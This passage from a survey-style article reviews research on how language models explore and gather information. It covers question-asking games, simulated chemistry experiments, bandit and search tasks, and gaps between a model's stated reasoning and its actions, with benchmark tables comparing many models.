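| Qwen3-8B | visible | off | 77 | 16.0 | 0.42 |
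| Qwen3-8B | visible | on | 100 | 8.9 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | hidden | off | 8 | 29.6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | hidden | on | 94 | 15.8 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B | visible | off | 100 | 8.0 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-30B | visible | on | 100 | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | hidden | off | 10 | 29.1 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | hidden | on | 93 | 14.9 | 0.42 |

These are open models from Alibaba. Qwen3-8B is a single model with reasoning switched on or off, while the 30B rows compare two separately trained versions. A chain of thought helped in both comparisons, and it helped far more when the model had to keep track of the possibilities itself. This is good evidence that reasoning can help models gather information.

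The questions improved less than the rise from 8% to 94% suggests. Without reasoning and with the list hidden, Qwen3-8B gained an average of 4.95 of the 5.32 bits, so its questions had usually narrowed the list to one or two cities, but it failed to name the right one. The instructions may have contributed, because they tell the model to avoid questions that reveal the target, even though it must name the city to win. Failing to finish also lowers the gain per turn, because the model gains nothing from further turns once only one city is left. Llama-3.1-8B, an older model without a reasoning mode, won 81% of the games with the list hidden.

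The two 30B versions with the list visible give the cleanest comparison of question quality, because both won every game. Chain of thought raised the information gain from 0.70 to 0.78 bits per turn and shortened games by a little under one turn. Neither version had much room to improve, since questions that perfectly halved the remaining cities would still take five or six turns to isolate one of 40.

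Pedrozo and colleagues also used another model to extract every question the Qwen models considered in their reasoning before choosing one. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered about ten questions per turn and chose the best of them 19% of the time. Its chosen questions gained 0.41 bits on average, against 0.94 for the best ones. These figures make the model look worse at choosing than it was, because they are calculated with hindsight. The calculation scores each question by what it would have gained given the actual city, so if the city is Lagos, "Is it Lagos?" counts as the best question available. In one condition the best questions averaged 1.40 bits, although a yes/no question can gain at most 1 bit in expectation.

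Reasoning does not always help in such games. When Kriz and colleagues turned on reasoning in Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, it solved fewer games of Twenty Questions in all four categories: animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The expected information gain per question rose only for countries. The same model did best in every category after they trained its reasoning to produce informative questions, so its earlier poor results reflected what it had learned to reason about. All of these models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how much reasoning helps the strongest current models.

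### Choosing experiments in chemistry

A model may lose a guessing game because it asked poor questions or because it drew the wrong conclusion from good ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) separates these causes in a simulated chemistry problem. A catalyst turns a starting material, the substrate, into a product, and 20 known mechanisms could explain how. For example, in some the catalyst must first be activated, and in others it gradually stops working.

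For each of its five experiments, the agent sets the starting concentrations of substrate, product and catalyst. A simulator runs the reaction and takes noisy measurements at six moments. A fitting program then scores how well each of the 20 mechanisms explains all the measurements so far, and the agent sees those scores before it designs the next experiment.

An agent succeeds if the fitting program ranks the true mechanism as the best fit after five experiments, whatever the agent itself believes. Since the program and the 200 test reactions are the same for every agent, one agent can consistently beat another only by choosing more informative experiments.

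Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 61% of the reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 57.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 52%. Kuroki and colleagues also tested a fixed plan that spread five experiments widely over the possible concentrations and ignored all results. The plan succeeded on 46.5%. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47%, and the other five models did no better than the plan. Seven of the ten models therefore gained little or nothing from seeing each result before choosing the next experiment. All ten now have stronger successors.

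Better experiments were available than the ones the models chose. A program that simulated the mechanisms under 100 possible conditions and picked the condition with the highest approximate information gain beat every model. Unlike the models, the program could run simulations while planning.

To find out where the planning went wrong, two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, graded the agents' written reasoning on 40 of the reactions. They read 120 pieces of reasoning from each agent, from the second, third and fourth experiments, and scored each of four steps 0, 1 or 2.

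| Step | What full marks require | Result across the ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Updating beliefs | The favoured mechanisms match the fit scores | Near the ceiling for all |
| Telling hypotheses apart | Names the specific reaction step where they differ | High, but lower for GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Designing the experiment | The chosen concentrations directly test that difference | Varied widely |
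| Predicting the outcome | Says what each mechanism would visibly produce | Varied widely |

Ranking the models by experiment-design score gave almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The rank correlation between prediction scores and success rates was 0.74.

Two attempts at the same reaction show what the graders were looking for. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 had narrowed the possibilities to nearly the same few mechanisms. In one, the catalyst needs a second molecule of substrate before it can work, while in two others it only has to be activated. Gemini proposed using very little substrate, so that the reaction should stall if it needs the second molecule and keep going otherwise. Mistral focused on whether activation was reversible, which differed between its two leading candidates. It then proposed adding product at the start to see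 whether the system would "reset". Adding product is not directly related to reversible activation, and Mistral did not say what result each mechanism would give.

Both the success rates and the graded steps indicate that the models' weakness is in choosing what to do next. Their near-perfect scores for updating beliefs are less impressive than they look, because the fitting program had already turned the measurements into a score for every mechanism. A model could get full marks by noticing which of 20 numbers were lowest. The benchmark does not test whether models can draw the same conclusions from the raw measurements.

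The graded steps are also weaker evidence than the success rates. The graders saw only the written reasoning and did not check how informative the proposed experiment turned out to be, so a poor experiment with a persuasive rationale could earn full marks. Two researchers with chemistry training scored 60 of the same pieces of reasoning. On prediction, both ranked the models much as the graders had, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.92. On experiment design, the correlations were 0.82 for one researcher and 0.58 for the other, and with only ten models, the lower figure is compatible with no agreement. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also graded a set of models that included themselves, though Kuroki and colleagues left out the scores that each gave itself.

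A prompt can improve a model's written reasoning without detectably improving its results. Kuroki and colleagues retested nine models with instructions that spelled out all four steps. Prediction scores rose for all nine, but success rates changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from chance.

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may not have needed to reason about chemistry. It still succeeded on 60.5% of the reactions when the descriptions of the 20 mechanisms were removed and it saw only labels and fit scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 57.5% to 44%. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have switched strategies, since it spread its experiments more widely without the descriptions.

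### What remains hard

In open-ended guessing games, models tend to make progress early and then stall. Huang and colleagues found that the entropy of the remaining candidates in Twenty Questions fell quickly at first and often levelled off later. *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026) reports the same pattern in a game where models try to identify an object's use by asking about its material, shape, size and surface. The models gained useful information for about five turns, though far less than the best possible questions would have given them. After that, the gain fell towards zero while the models were still unsure of the answer.

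Late questions can be as informative as early ones, since halving eight candidates gains one bit, just as halving eight million does. But good late questions are harder to think of. Early questions can use broad categories such as "animal" or "made of metal", whereas separating eight similar animals takes a feature that happens to divide those eight.

Situation puzzles are odd short stories with a hidden explanation. They don't come with a list of possible explanations, so a model has to think of some before it can ask questions that rule out half of them. In one puzzle, a boy knocks a man over outside a school and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the boy asked which class he was in, and the man, who is nearly 30, was pleased to look so young.

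Yue and colleagues gave 46 such puzzles to six models. No model solved any of them without asking questions. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash did best and solved 14 (30.4%), while Qwen3-max solved two. Extra rounds helped the better models most. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, solved only 17.4% with five rounds. All six models date from the second half of 2025, so the scores don't show how well the strongest models do now.

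The same format produced much higher scores in mathematics. On 52 hard problems, models could ask a judge that had the full solution whether an intermediate claim was true, and Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9%. Independent attempts that used about as many tokens scored roughly 20% to 50% lower across the models. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts underestimate what models can do, but the comparison favours the interactive format because the judge supplies information unavailable in separate attempts. In their sample problem, a model proposed the key condition in its sixth question, and once the judge confirmed it, only a short calculation remained.

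Questions helped much less when the task was to recreate a web page from a vague description. All six models did better with questions than in a single attempt, but GPT-5-mini, which finished highest, rose only from 54.6 to 57.6. Twenty yes/no replies carry at most 20 bits, too few to settle all the unknown details of a web page.

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of task types in *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They built 474 small games with five levels of difficulty. Each game has a hidden set, sequence, tree or network, which the model queries before submitting an answer. In a very simple game of this kind, the model could find a number from 1 to 4 by asking whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 2. Some games require deduction from stated rules, and others require inferring a rule from examples. In abductive games, the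 model must infer the most plausible cause of an outcome.

Success rates ranged from 44% for Qwen3-max to 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude 4.5 almost matched Gemini's rate but needed 12.9 turns per solved game, compared with Gemini's 6.8. Fan and colleagues discarded games that were very easy or very hard for their trial models. The overall rates partly reflect this selection, so the differences between conditions are more informative.

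| Success rate (%) | Qwen3-max | DeepSeek 3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 43.7 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 74.2 |
| Deductive games with sequences | 68.9 | 67.1 | 80.9 | 86.8 |
| Abductive games with sets | 26.7 | 25.0 | 24.1 | 57.5 |
| All games, after one corrected reply | 36.0 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 57.6 |
| All games, with every reply supplied | 46.3 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 70.8 |

All four models did worst on abductive games with sets. Fan and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code favours deduction, and that sets lack the order or links that help a model organise what it has learned. Some of the difficulty may come from the games themselves, because several causes can fit the same outcome. However, a manual review removed about 70 games that were ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable.

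In the version with a corrected reply, the game gives a wrong answer to the model's second question and corrects it one turn later. This change alone lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by almost 17 points. No fitting program recalculates the scores here, so the model itself must work out which of its conclusions depended on the false reply.

The last row of the table shows a matched comparison in which the model receives the replies to every question it could have asked, so it no longer has to choose questions. GPT-5.4 gained about six points and Qwen3-max about three, while the other two models did slightly worse. Success should have risen sharply if poor questions were the main obstacle, so most of the failures in these games seem to come from what models do with the replies. The full list of replies is long and mostly redundant, which may have hidden some of the benefit. Badly formatted queries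 and answers also caused many of the failures in the interactive games, especially for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Huang and colleagues found that models also differ in how well they use the answers they get. They gave different models the same questions and replies from finished games of Twenty Questions, and stronger models named the target more often. In the chemistry benchmark, the fitting program interprets the results for every agent, so differences in the choice of experiments show up clearly.

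## Stopping exploration too early

A model can also fail because it stops looking while it still has actions left. Exploration means taking an action for what it will reveal, even when another action looks better now. Exploitation means using the option that looks best so far. Under-exploration means settling on an option before trying enough others to know whether it is good. For example, a buyer with time to call 20 suppliers might call three, then spend the afternoon negotiating with the cheapest. Even if the buyer asked all three the right questions, they called too few suppliers to know whether they had found a good one.

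### Early experiments with bandits

The standard test of this trade-off is the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options that pay out with fixed but unknown probabilities and sees only the result of the option it chose. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024). In the main problem, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. In more than 60% of its 500-round runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button early on and never tried it again.

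Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt hinted that it should explore, gave it a running table of each button's average payout and told it to reason step by step. Without the table it failed, so a chain of thought was not enough by itself. The models tested date from 2023.

GPT-5 showed the same weakness in a simpler test. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it passed each arithmetic question to one of two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In runs of 50 rounds, it tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds, and often on the worse one. A few rounds give almost no evidence about which helper is better, so GPT-5 had no good reason to stop comparing them that early. Choosing the worse helper is more excusable, because even 25 tries of each would identify the better one only about three times in four.

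A model sometimes stops exploring early because of what it already believes. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the options names that hinted, rightly or wrongly, at which was best. With helpful names, Qwen3-32B chose the best of three options immediately and lost nothing by ignoring the others. With misleading names, it had tried only 1.7 of the three on average by the ninth turn, and its regret was 0.79 (perfect play scores 0). Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all three and had a regret of 0.27.

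Harris and Slivkins (2026), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately and found reasoning models most promising for exploitation. That fits with these models' training on static tasks.

### Three searches with planted traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three search problems that each contain a tempting but inferior solution. The model is told how many queries it has and is scored on the best solution it finds.

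In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by querying its height at one position at a time, between 0 and 10. The main example has seven hills with heights from 1 to 5 and one narrow peak with a height of 20. The peak is higher than the hills across only about a quarter of a unit, so the first few queries usually miss it and find a hill. A systematic search would find it easily, because 48 evenly spaced queries would be 0.21 apart and at least one would land on the peak.

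In TreeSearch, the model explores a branching network of 772 points with hidden values, and can query only neighbours of points it already knows. Six branches leave the starting point, and each soon divides into five similar chains. Three branches are traps, which start at 2 and gain 1 at each of the next six steps, but then gain only 1 every four steps and end at about 16. The three good branches start at 1 and gain 4 at every step, up to 45. A good branch looks worse than a trap only at its first point, and its second is worth 5, compared with 3 in a trap. Checking two points on every branch and then following a good one to its end takes only 22 queries.

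MaxSatSearch has 15 switches and 120 hidden conditions, and the model learns only how many conditions each setting of the switches meets. Eighty of the conditions are copies of one that requires four particular switches to be set correctly. The other 40 depend on the remaining switches. A model that changes one switch at a time can improve its score on those 40, but it usually learns nothing about the 80 copies, which give no partial credit. Random settings work better because each has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting the repeated condition, so 24 of them have about a 79% chance of meeting it at least once.

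JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. The HillSearch program spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and spends the rest near the best point found. The TreeSearch program picks its next point at random, but favours those next to high values. The MaxSatSearch program tries random settings for half of its queries, then changes single switches in the best one. These are the average scores with 48 queries, as a fraction of the maximum:

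| Model | Reasoning | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | medium | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 nano | minimal | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 nano | medium | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Simple program | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

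The simple programs also beat the three other models tested. The programs' designers knew about the traps, which gave the programs an advantage, but their success did not depend on precise settings. On HillSearch, for example, any version beat every model if it spread at least half of its queries widely.

Transcripts from Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, show how the searches went wrong. In a typical failed HillSearch run, it spread its first six queries over the range, then made the other 42 near hills it had already found. In TreeSearch, it followed almost every branch it entered to the end. In some MaxSatSearch runs, it found a fairly high score and then submitted the same setting repeatedly.

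More reasoning did not reliably help. On the main HillSearch curve, it lowered the scores of GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-8B and raised that of GPT-5 nano. On a second curve, all three effects were reversed. In a summary of their work, JafariRaviz and colleagues write, "Language models can reason, but they do not search well." The claim about search is well supported for these models, but the experiment provides little evidence about strong reasoners, because they ran the full GPT-5 only at minimal effort and cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 2,048 tokens per query. All of the models date from 2024 and 2025.

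JafariRaviz and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini over a wide range of query budgets, and both improved much more slowly than the simple programs as the budget grew. GPT-5's TreeSearch score rose from 0.58 with 36 queries to 0.77 with 60, but its HillSearch score fell from 0.85 with 36 queries to 0.72 with 48, though this drop may be due to chance.

### Why four short searches can beat one long one

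JafariRaviz and colleagues found that dividing the 48 queries among independent runs and keeping the best result often improved the models' performance. With four runs of 12 queries, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 on TreeSearch, and GPT-5 nano's at medium effort rose from 0.48 to 0.96 on HillSearch. These gains are surprising because the runs don't share results, and an ideal agent could do at least as well by making all 48 queries in a single run.

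Splitting helps an agent that makes its most important choice early and never revises it. Suppose an agent in TreeSearch picks one of the six branches at random and follows it to the end. One run finds the maximum half the time and scores 0.68 on average. With four runs, at least one finds the maximum 15 times in 16, and the best score averages 0.95. Most of the models scored close to 0.68 with one run and 0.95 with four, as if they had chosen branches at random.

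Each run still needs at least 12 queries to finish a good branch, which is 12 points long. With 36 queries in total, GPT-5 scored 0.93 when they were split into three runs of 12 but only 0.65 when split into four runs of nine.

More generally, let $q(n)$ be the probability that one run of $n$ queries succeeds. Splitting $N$ queries into $p$ runs helps if

$$1 - \left(1 - q(N/p)\right)^p > q(N)$$

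If a run of 12 queries succeeds 20% of the time and a run of 48 succeeds 40% of the time, at least one of four short runs succeeds 59% of the time, so splitting is better. But if the short run succeeds 49% of the time and the long one 98%, at least one of four short runs succeeds only 93% of the time. Splitting therefore helps most where a long run usually fails. GPT-5 already did fairly well on MaxSatSearch, and splitting its queries four ways changed its score from 0.78 to 0.76.

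The second remedy was to replace the history with a summary at regular intervals. JafariRaviz and colleagues tried this only on Qwen2.5-7B. With the best number of summaries for each task, the model's score rose from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. These gains could have come from the shorter history or from other text in the summaries. The summaries included a statement that the model was a new agent taking over from another, and the HillSearch version also included a list of the largest unexplored gaps and a question about whether the previous agent had got stuck.

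Neither remedy closed the gap with the simple program on a broader set of 50 randomly generated problems per task. Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 with four summaries and to 0.37 with four runs, while the program scored 0.75.

### Searches that models do well

Models of the same period did very well in the simpler version of Feature World, a Google DeepMind game described in *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* (Sawyer, Ke and colleagues, 2024). The model sees a set of objects with different colours and shapes. Objects with one particular feature, such as being blue, give a reward, but the model isn't told which feature. It tests objects one at a time and gets only as many tests as the best possible strategy could need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and both Gemini 2.5 models found a rewarding object about as often as that strategy did. When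 the reward required two features together, such as a blue cube, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to the best possible result.

Newer models are also good at exploring maps. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a grid that reveals each square only when the agent enters it. The agent must find and complete several linked tasks to reach a goal. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time. Models that wasted fewer exploration steps succeeded much more often ($R^2$ = 0.947), partly because the game doesn't let an agent complete a task it hasn't found.

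Weaker models improved with simple help. One sentence telling GPT-4.1 to prioritise exploration raised its success rate from 63% to 80%. In another test, an explicit record of the map and tasks raised its success rate from 63% to 93%.

In Feature World and on these maps, an agent can tell that it hasn't finished because it has no rewarding object or hasn't reached the goal. In *Failing to Explore*, the agent always has a best answer so far and no signal of whether a better one exists. The models seem to fail mainly by settling for a decent answer when they lack such a signal. This comparison is only suggestive, because the games and some of the models differ.

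Sawyer and colleagues found that models also struggle to use what they learn in one attempt to do better in the next. In their version of the game Alchemy, the agent applies potions to stones to make them more valuable. Hidden rules determine what each potion does, and they stay the same for ten trials, so what the agent learns early should help it later. Without help, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini scored better than a simple strategy with no memory, but no model improved significantly over the ten trials. Gemini had already learned enough to do well in its first trial, while the other models' scores started low and stayed low.

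Telling the models some general principles of the game raised every model's score, though only slightly for Gemini. Asking them after each trial to summarise what they had learned also raised every score. With these summaries, all the models except o4-mini improved significantly from the first trial to the later ones.

Sawyer and colleagues also changed the rules without warning halfway through 20 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fully when given summaries and some of the general principles, but their performance collapsed without this help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning mode, also adapted, so adapting did not strictly require a long chain of thought. Each condition had only ten runs, and all these models are now old.

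### When stopping early is sensible

Exploration often costs something, and early commitment can then be the right decision. *Why wait?* (2026) gives a simple rule for when to try something new. A safe option pays $F$ each time. An untried option pays 1 each time with probability $\psi$ and otherwise pays nothing, and one try shows which. If a reward one step later is worth $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now, the agent should try the new option when

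$$F < \frac{\psi}{1 - \gamma + \gamma\psi}$$

Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 0.5 and the new one has a 10% chance of being good. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.53, so the agent should try the new option. With $\gamma$ = 0.8, it is 0.36, so the agent should stay with the safe option.

Real searches can be expensive. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 reached its best result after spending $75, then spent another $82 without improving on it. The agent could not have known in advance that the extra spending would not help.

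Lost payouts are a weak justification for GPT-4's limited exploration of the five buttons. Testing another button gives up at most 0.2 of a payout on average, and the model had hundreds of rounds to benefit from what it found. Standard algorithms that explored more also earned substantially more.

In *Failing to Explore*, the model has no reason to stop early, because low readings do not reduce the final score and saving queries gains nothing. This setting also changes the best strategy. Guha (2026) points out in *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* that the Gittins index, a rule that is optimal when rewards add up over time and later ones count for less, is not optimal for a fixed exploration budget followed by one final choice.

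### Newer models in a simulated laboratory

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested more recent models with a fixed budget of this kind. An agent has 60 measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and is scored only on the true value of its final choice. Only 7% of candidates work at all. The measurements are noisy, so the agent must divide them between trying new candidates and retesting promising ones. Karim and Keon used one artificially generated set of values and two from real proteins. The best candidate in each set has a value of 8.76. The table gives results for the generated set and one of the proteins, GB1.

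| Agent | Repeat tests, generated (%) | Final value, generated | Repeat tests, GB1 (%) | Final value, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75 | 7.62 | 63 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 | 7.70 | 92 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91 | 7.76 | 96 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44 | 7.67 | 19 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 7.69 | 11 | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24 | 7.87 | 1 | 6.09 |

The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate and repeats a fixed number of tests per round. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which worked best, an advantage the models did not have. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 clearly explored too little. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates with its 60 measurements. All three models still spent at least half of their measurements on repeats when every reading was exact, so noise does not explain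 why they explored so little.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model, did about as well as the simple rule on GB1, but not on the generated set. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake there, trying many candidates and often choosing one based on a single lucky reading.

In the 2024 bandit experiments, GPT-4 needed a table of average results to succeed. A similar table changed the rate of repeat tests here by at most five percentage points, but a list of ten untried candidates sharply reduced repeat tests in all three models that explored too little. On GB1, the list also raised the final values of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units. A model choosing among five buttons can see every option, but one searching 160,000 strings has to come up with the next one itself, and most of its suggestions do not work. Some models that appear to settle too soon may have been unable to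 come up with more candidates.

Longer reasoning did not solve either problem. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still used most of their measurements on repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens before a single round, yet in 78% of its runs on the generated set it had measured its final choice only once.

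## Reasoning correctly and then acting differently

A language model shows a knowing-doing gap when it reasons correctly about which action to take and then takes a different one. For example, it may write, with good reason, that it should try another button, and then press the same one again. Repeated presses alone don't establish this gap, because the model may have misjudged which button is best.

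Other failures can look the same from outside. Suppose the pump's fault lies in the cable or the motor, and the model orders a new motor without checking. If it never realised that a reading at the motor's terminals would settle the question, the cause is ignorance. Under-exploration means only that the model stopped looking too soon, whatever it wrote beforehand. A model can also choose the right reading but make a formatting error, so that the harness rejects the request. *HaReCAP* (2026) describes this problem in Robotouille, a text-based simulated environment that accepts an action only if it exactly matches an entry on a list.

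*Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term more broadly, including for models that write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when they carry it out. It recommends having a program run the algorithm instead, which works for execution errors but does not help a model that finishes the calculation correctly and then ignores the result.

### A rule for trying uncertain options

To measure the gap, researchers need a task where a calculation determines the right action. For bandits, the upper-confidence-bound rule provides one. It gives each option $i$ a score:

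$$\text{UCB}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the option's average payout so far, $n_i$ is how often the agent has tried it, and $t$ is the total number of tries. The agent picks the option with the highest score. The square root is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the agent starts by trying each option once.

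Suppose the agent has tried option A 20 times, with an average payout of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.5. Then $t$ is 22, and the scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.6 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 22}{20}} \approx 1.16 \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 22}{2}} \approx 2.26$$

The rule picks B, while a greedy agent compares only the averages and picks A. Two tries give little information about B, which could easily be the better option. If B keeps averaging 0.5, the rule tries it 13 more times before returning to A.

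The rule is a common benchmark because it loses little through wrong choices. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) explains that the total payout lost this way grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no other rule can achieve slower growth in the long run.

### Calculating the right choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, used the rule to compare a model's reasoning with its actions. They told Gemma2 27B, an open Google model from 2024, to write out the algorithm, count the tries, calculate each option's score and act on the scores. The model played 64 bandit problems for 50 rounds each.

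Reasoning counted as correct if it gave the highest score to the right option, even if it contained small arithmetic errors. An action counted as optimal if it took that option, and as greedy if it took the highest-scoring option among those the model had already tried. Actions that fit both descriptions counted as optimal.

Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly in 87% of rounds. In those rounds, it took the optimal action 21% of the time and a greedy one 58% of the time. The paper gives slightly different percentages elsewhere, but by any of these figures the model followed its correct calculation only about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

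An action can count as greedy only while at least one option is untried, because once the model has tried them all, the best-scoring option it has tried is also the best-scoring option overall. In those 58% of cases, then, the model passed over something it had never tried, although the rule it had just applied puts untried options first. So the gap here was mostly a failure to explore. When Schmied and colleagues made the model try every option once at the start, it used its results well enough to do almost as well as the upper-confidence-bound rule.

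They also documented two simpler failures, one of which was greediness. With ten options and 50 rounds, the 9B and 27B models tried 65% of the options on average and the 2B model tried 40%, and they rarely tried anything new after the tenth round. Written reasoning did increase exploration, since all three models tried about 25% of the options without a chain of thought.

The other failure was copying frequent actions. To test for it, Schmied and colleagues took short histories of random play and repeated the last action up to 100 times. With many repeats, the 2B model chose the repeated action 96% of the time, even when the history showed a higher reward for another action. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the best action in the history.

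Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning. In each round, the model wrote a short chain of thought and chose an option. Its reward was the payout, with a penalty if it named no valid option. Training raised total payouts for both models. For the 2B model, it also raised the share of the ten options tried by 12 percentage points. When the history repeated an action up to ten times, the 2B model chose that action 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after many repeats. Adding a bonus for trying each new option raised the share of options tried from 50% to 70%. When they trained the 2B model without a chain of thought, it barely matched the untrained model with one.

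Their abstract states that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but the evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27B model but report training results for the two smaller ones. The smaller models made better choices after training, but this could also be because they learned to calculate better.

### The gap in newer models

The Gemma2 models are old, fairly small and not reasoning models. They wrote out their steps because they were prompted to. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three options on Qwen2.5-7B, another non-reasoning model, from 2024. The model identified the right option in 13.7% of rounds, and chose it in 41.6% of those. Blind guessing would identify the right option a third of the time, so this model's main problem was that it could not do the calculation.

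Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had more recent models play poker and state a decision before acting, to see where any mismatch arises. The action contradicted the stated decision only 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model. Wang also searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise". This cruder method put Haiku's mismatch rate at 26%, because the model often mentions a move it then rejects. Some reported gaps between reasoning and action may therefore be measurement errors.

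More of the errors occurred before the models stated a decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when it needed only 16.7% to break even on a call. It restated a rule that requires a raise when the estimated chance is more than five points above the break-even chance, then decided to call because of the hand's "marginal strength". Haiku misapplied its stated rule like this in 11% of its decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in 3%. Nearly all of Haiku's departures from the rule were more cautious than the rule required. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, its departures fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

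This instruction helped so much that Haiku must have been able to compare two numbers already. It seems to have treated the rule as advice it could override. Overriding the rule is not always a mistake in poker, because the rule is crude and ignores how the opponents have been betting. Not all of these cases, therefore, show a model that knew the right action and took another.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tested 18 models on 1,076 tasks. They asked each model which tools a task required, and separately let it do the task with tools available. In the table, a model judged correctly if it named exactly the required tools, and acted correctly if it used exactly those tools.

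| Model | Tools needed: judged correctly (%) | Of those, acted correctly (%) | No tools needed: judged correctly (%) | Of those, acted correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | 97 | 55 | 8 | 78 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 96 | 96 | 25 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 98 | 89 | 29 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 97 | 94 | 45 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 90 | 68 | 33 |

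When a task required tools, reasoning almost closed the gap for Qwen3-235B. When a task required no tools, reasoning improved both models' judgement, but they usually called one anyway. On tasks that needed tools for only some steps, GPT-5.5 judged 71% correctly but acted correctly on only 19% of those.

A large gap between a model's judgments and its actions can be a sign of progress, since a model has to judge correctly before it can fail to act on that judgment. The mismatch is also less serious than it seems. An unnecessary call to a translation tool wastes a little time but may catch an error, and GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the tasks that needed no tools. Li and colleagues used a separate prompt to ask about tools, so a model may not have considered the question at all while doing the task. Contradictions within a single attempt are stronger evidence, and they still occur in recent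 models. In ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-5.5 has stated the right idea without following it.

### Doubting a question and answering it anyway

In an interactive task, the most important thing to know may be that a fact is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models act on that knowledge in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed one necessary number from each of 582 school arithmetic problems. For example, they removed the length of each sprint from a problem about how far a runner sprints in a week. They scored a response as correct only if it pointed out the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

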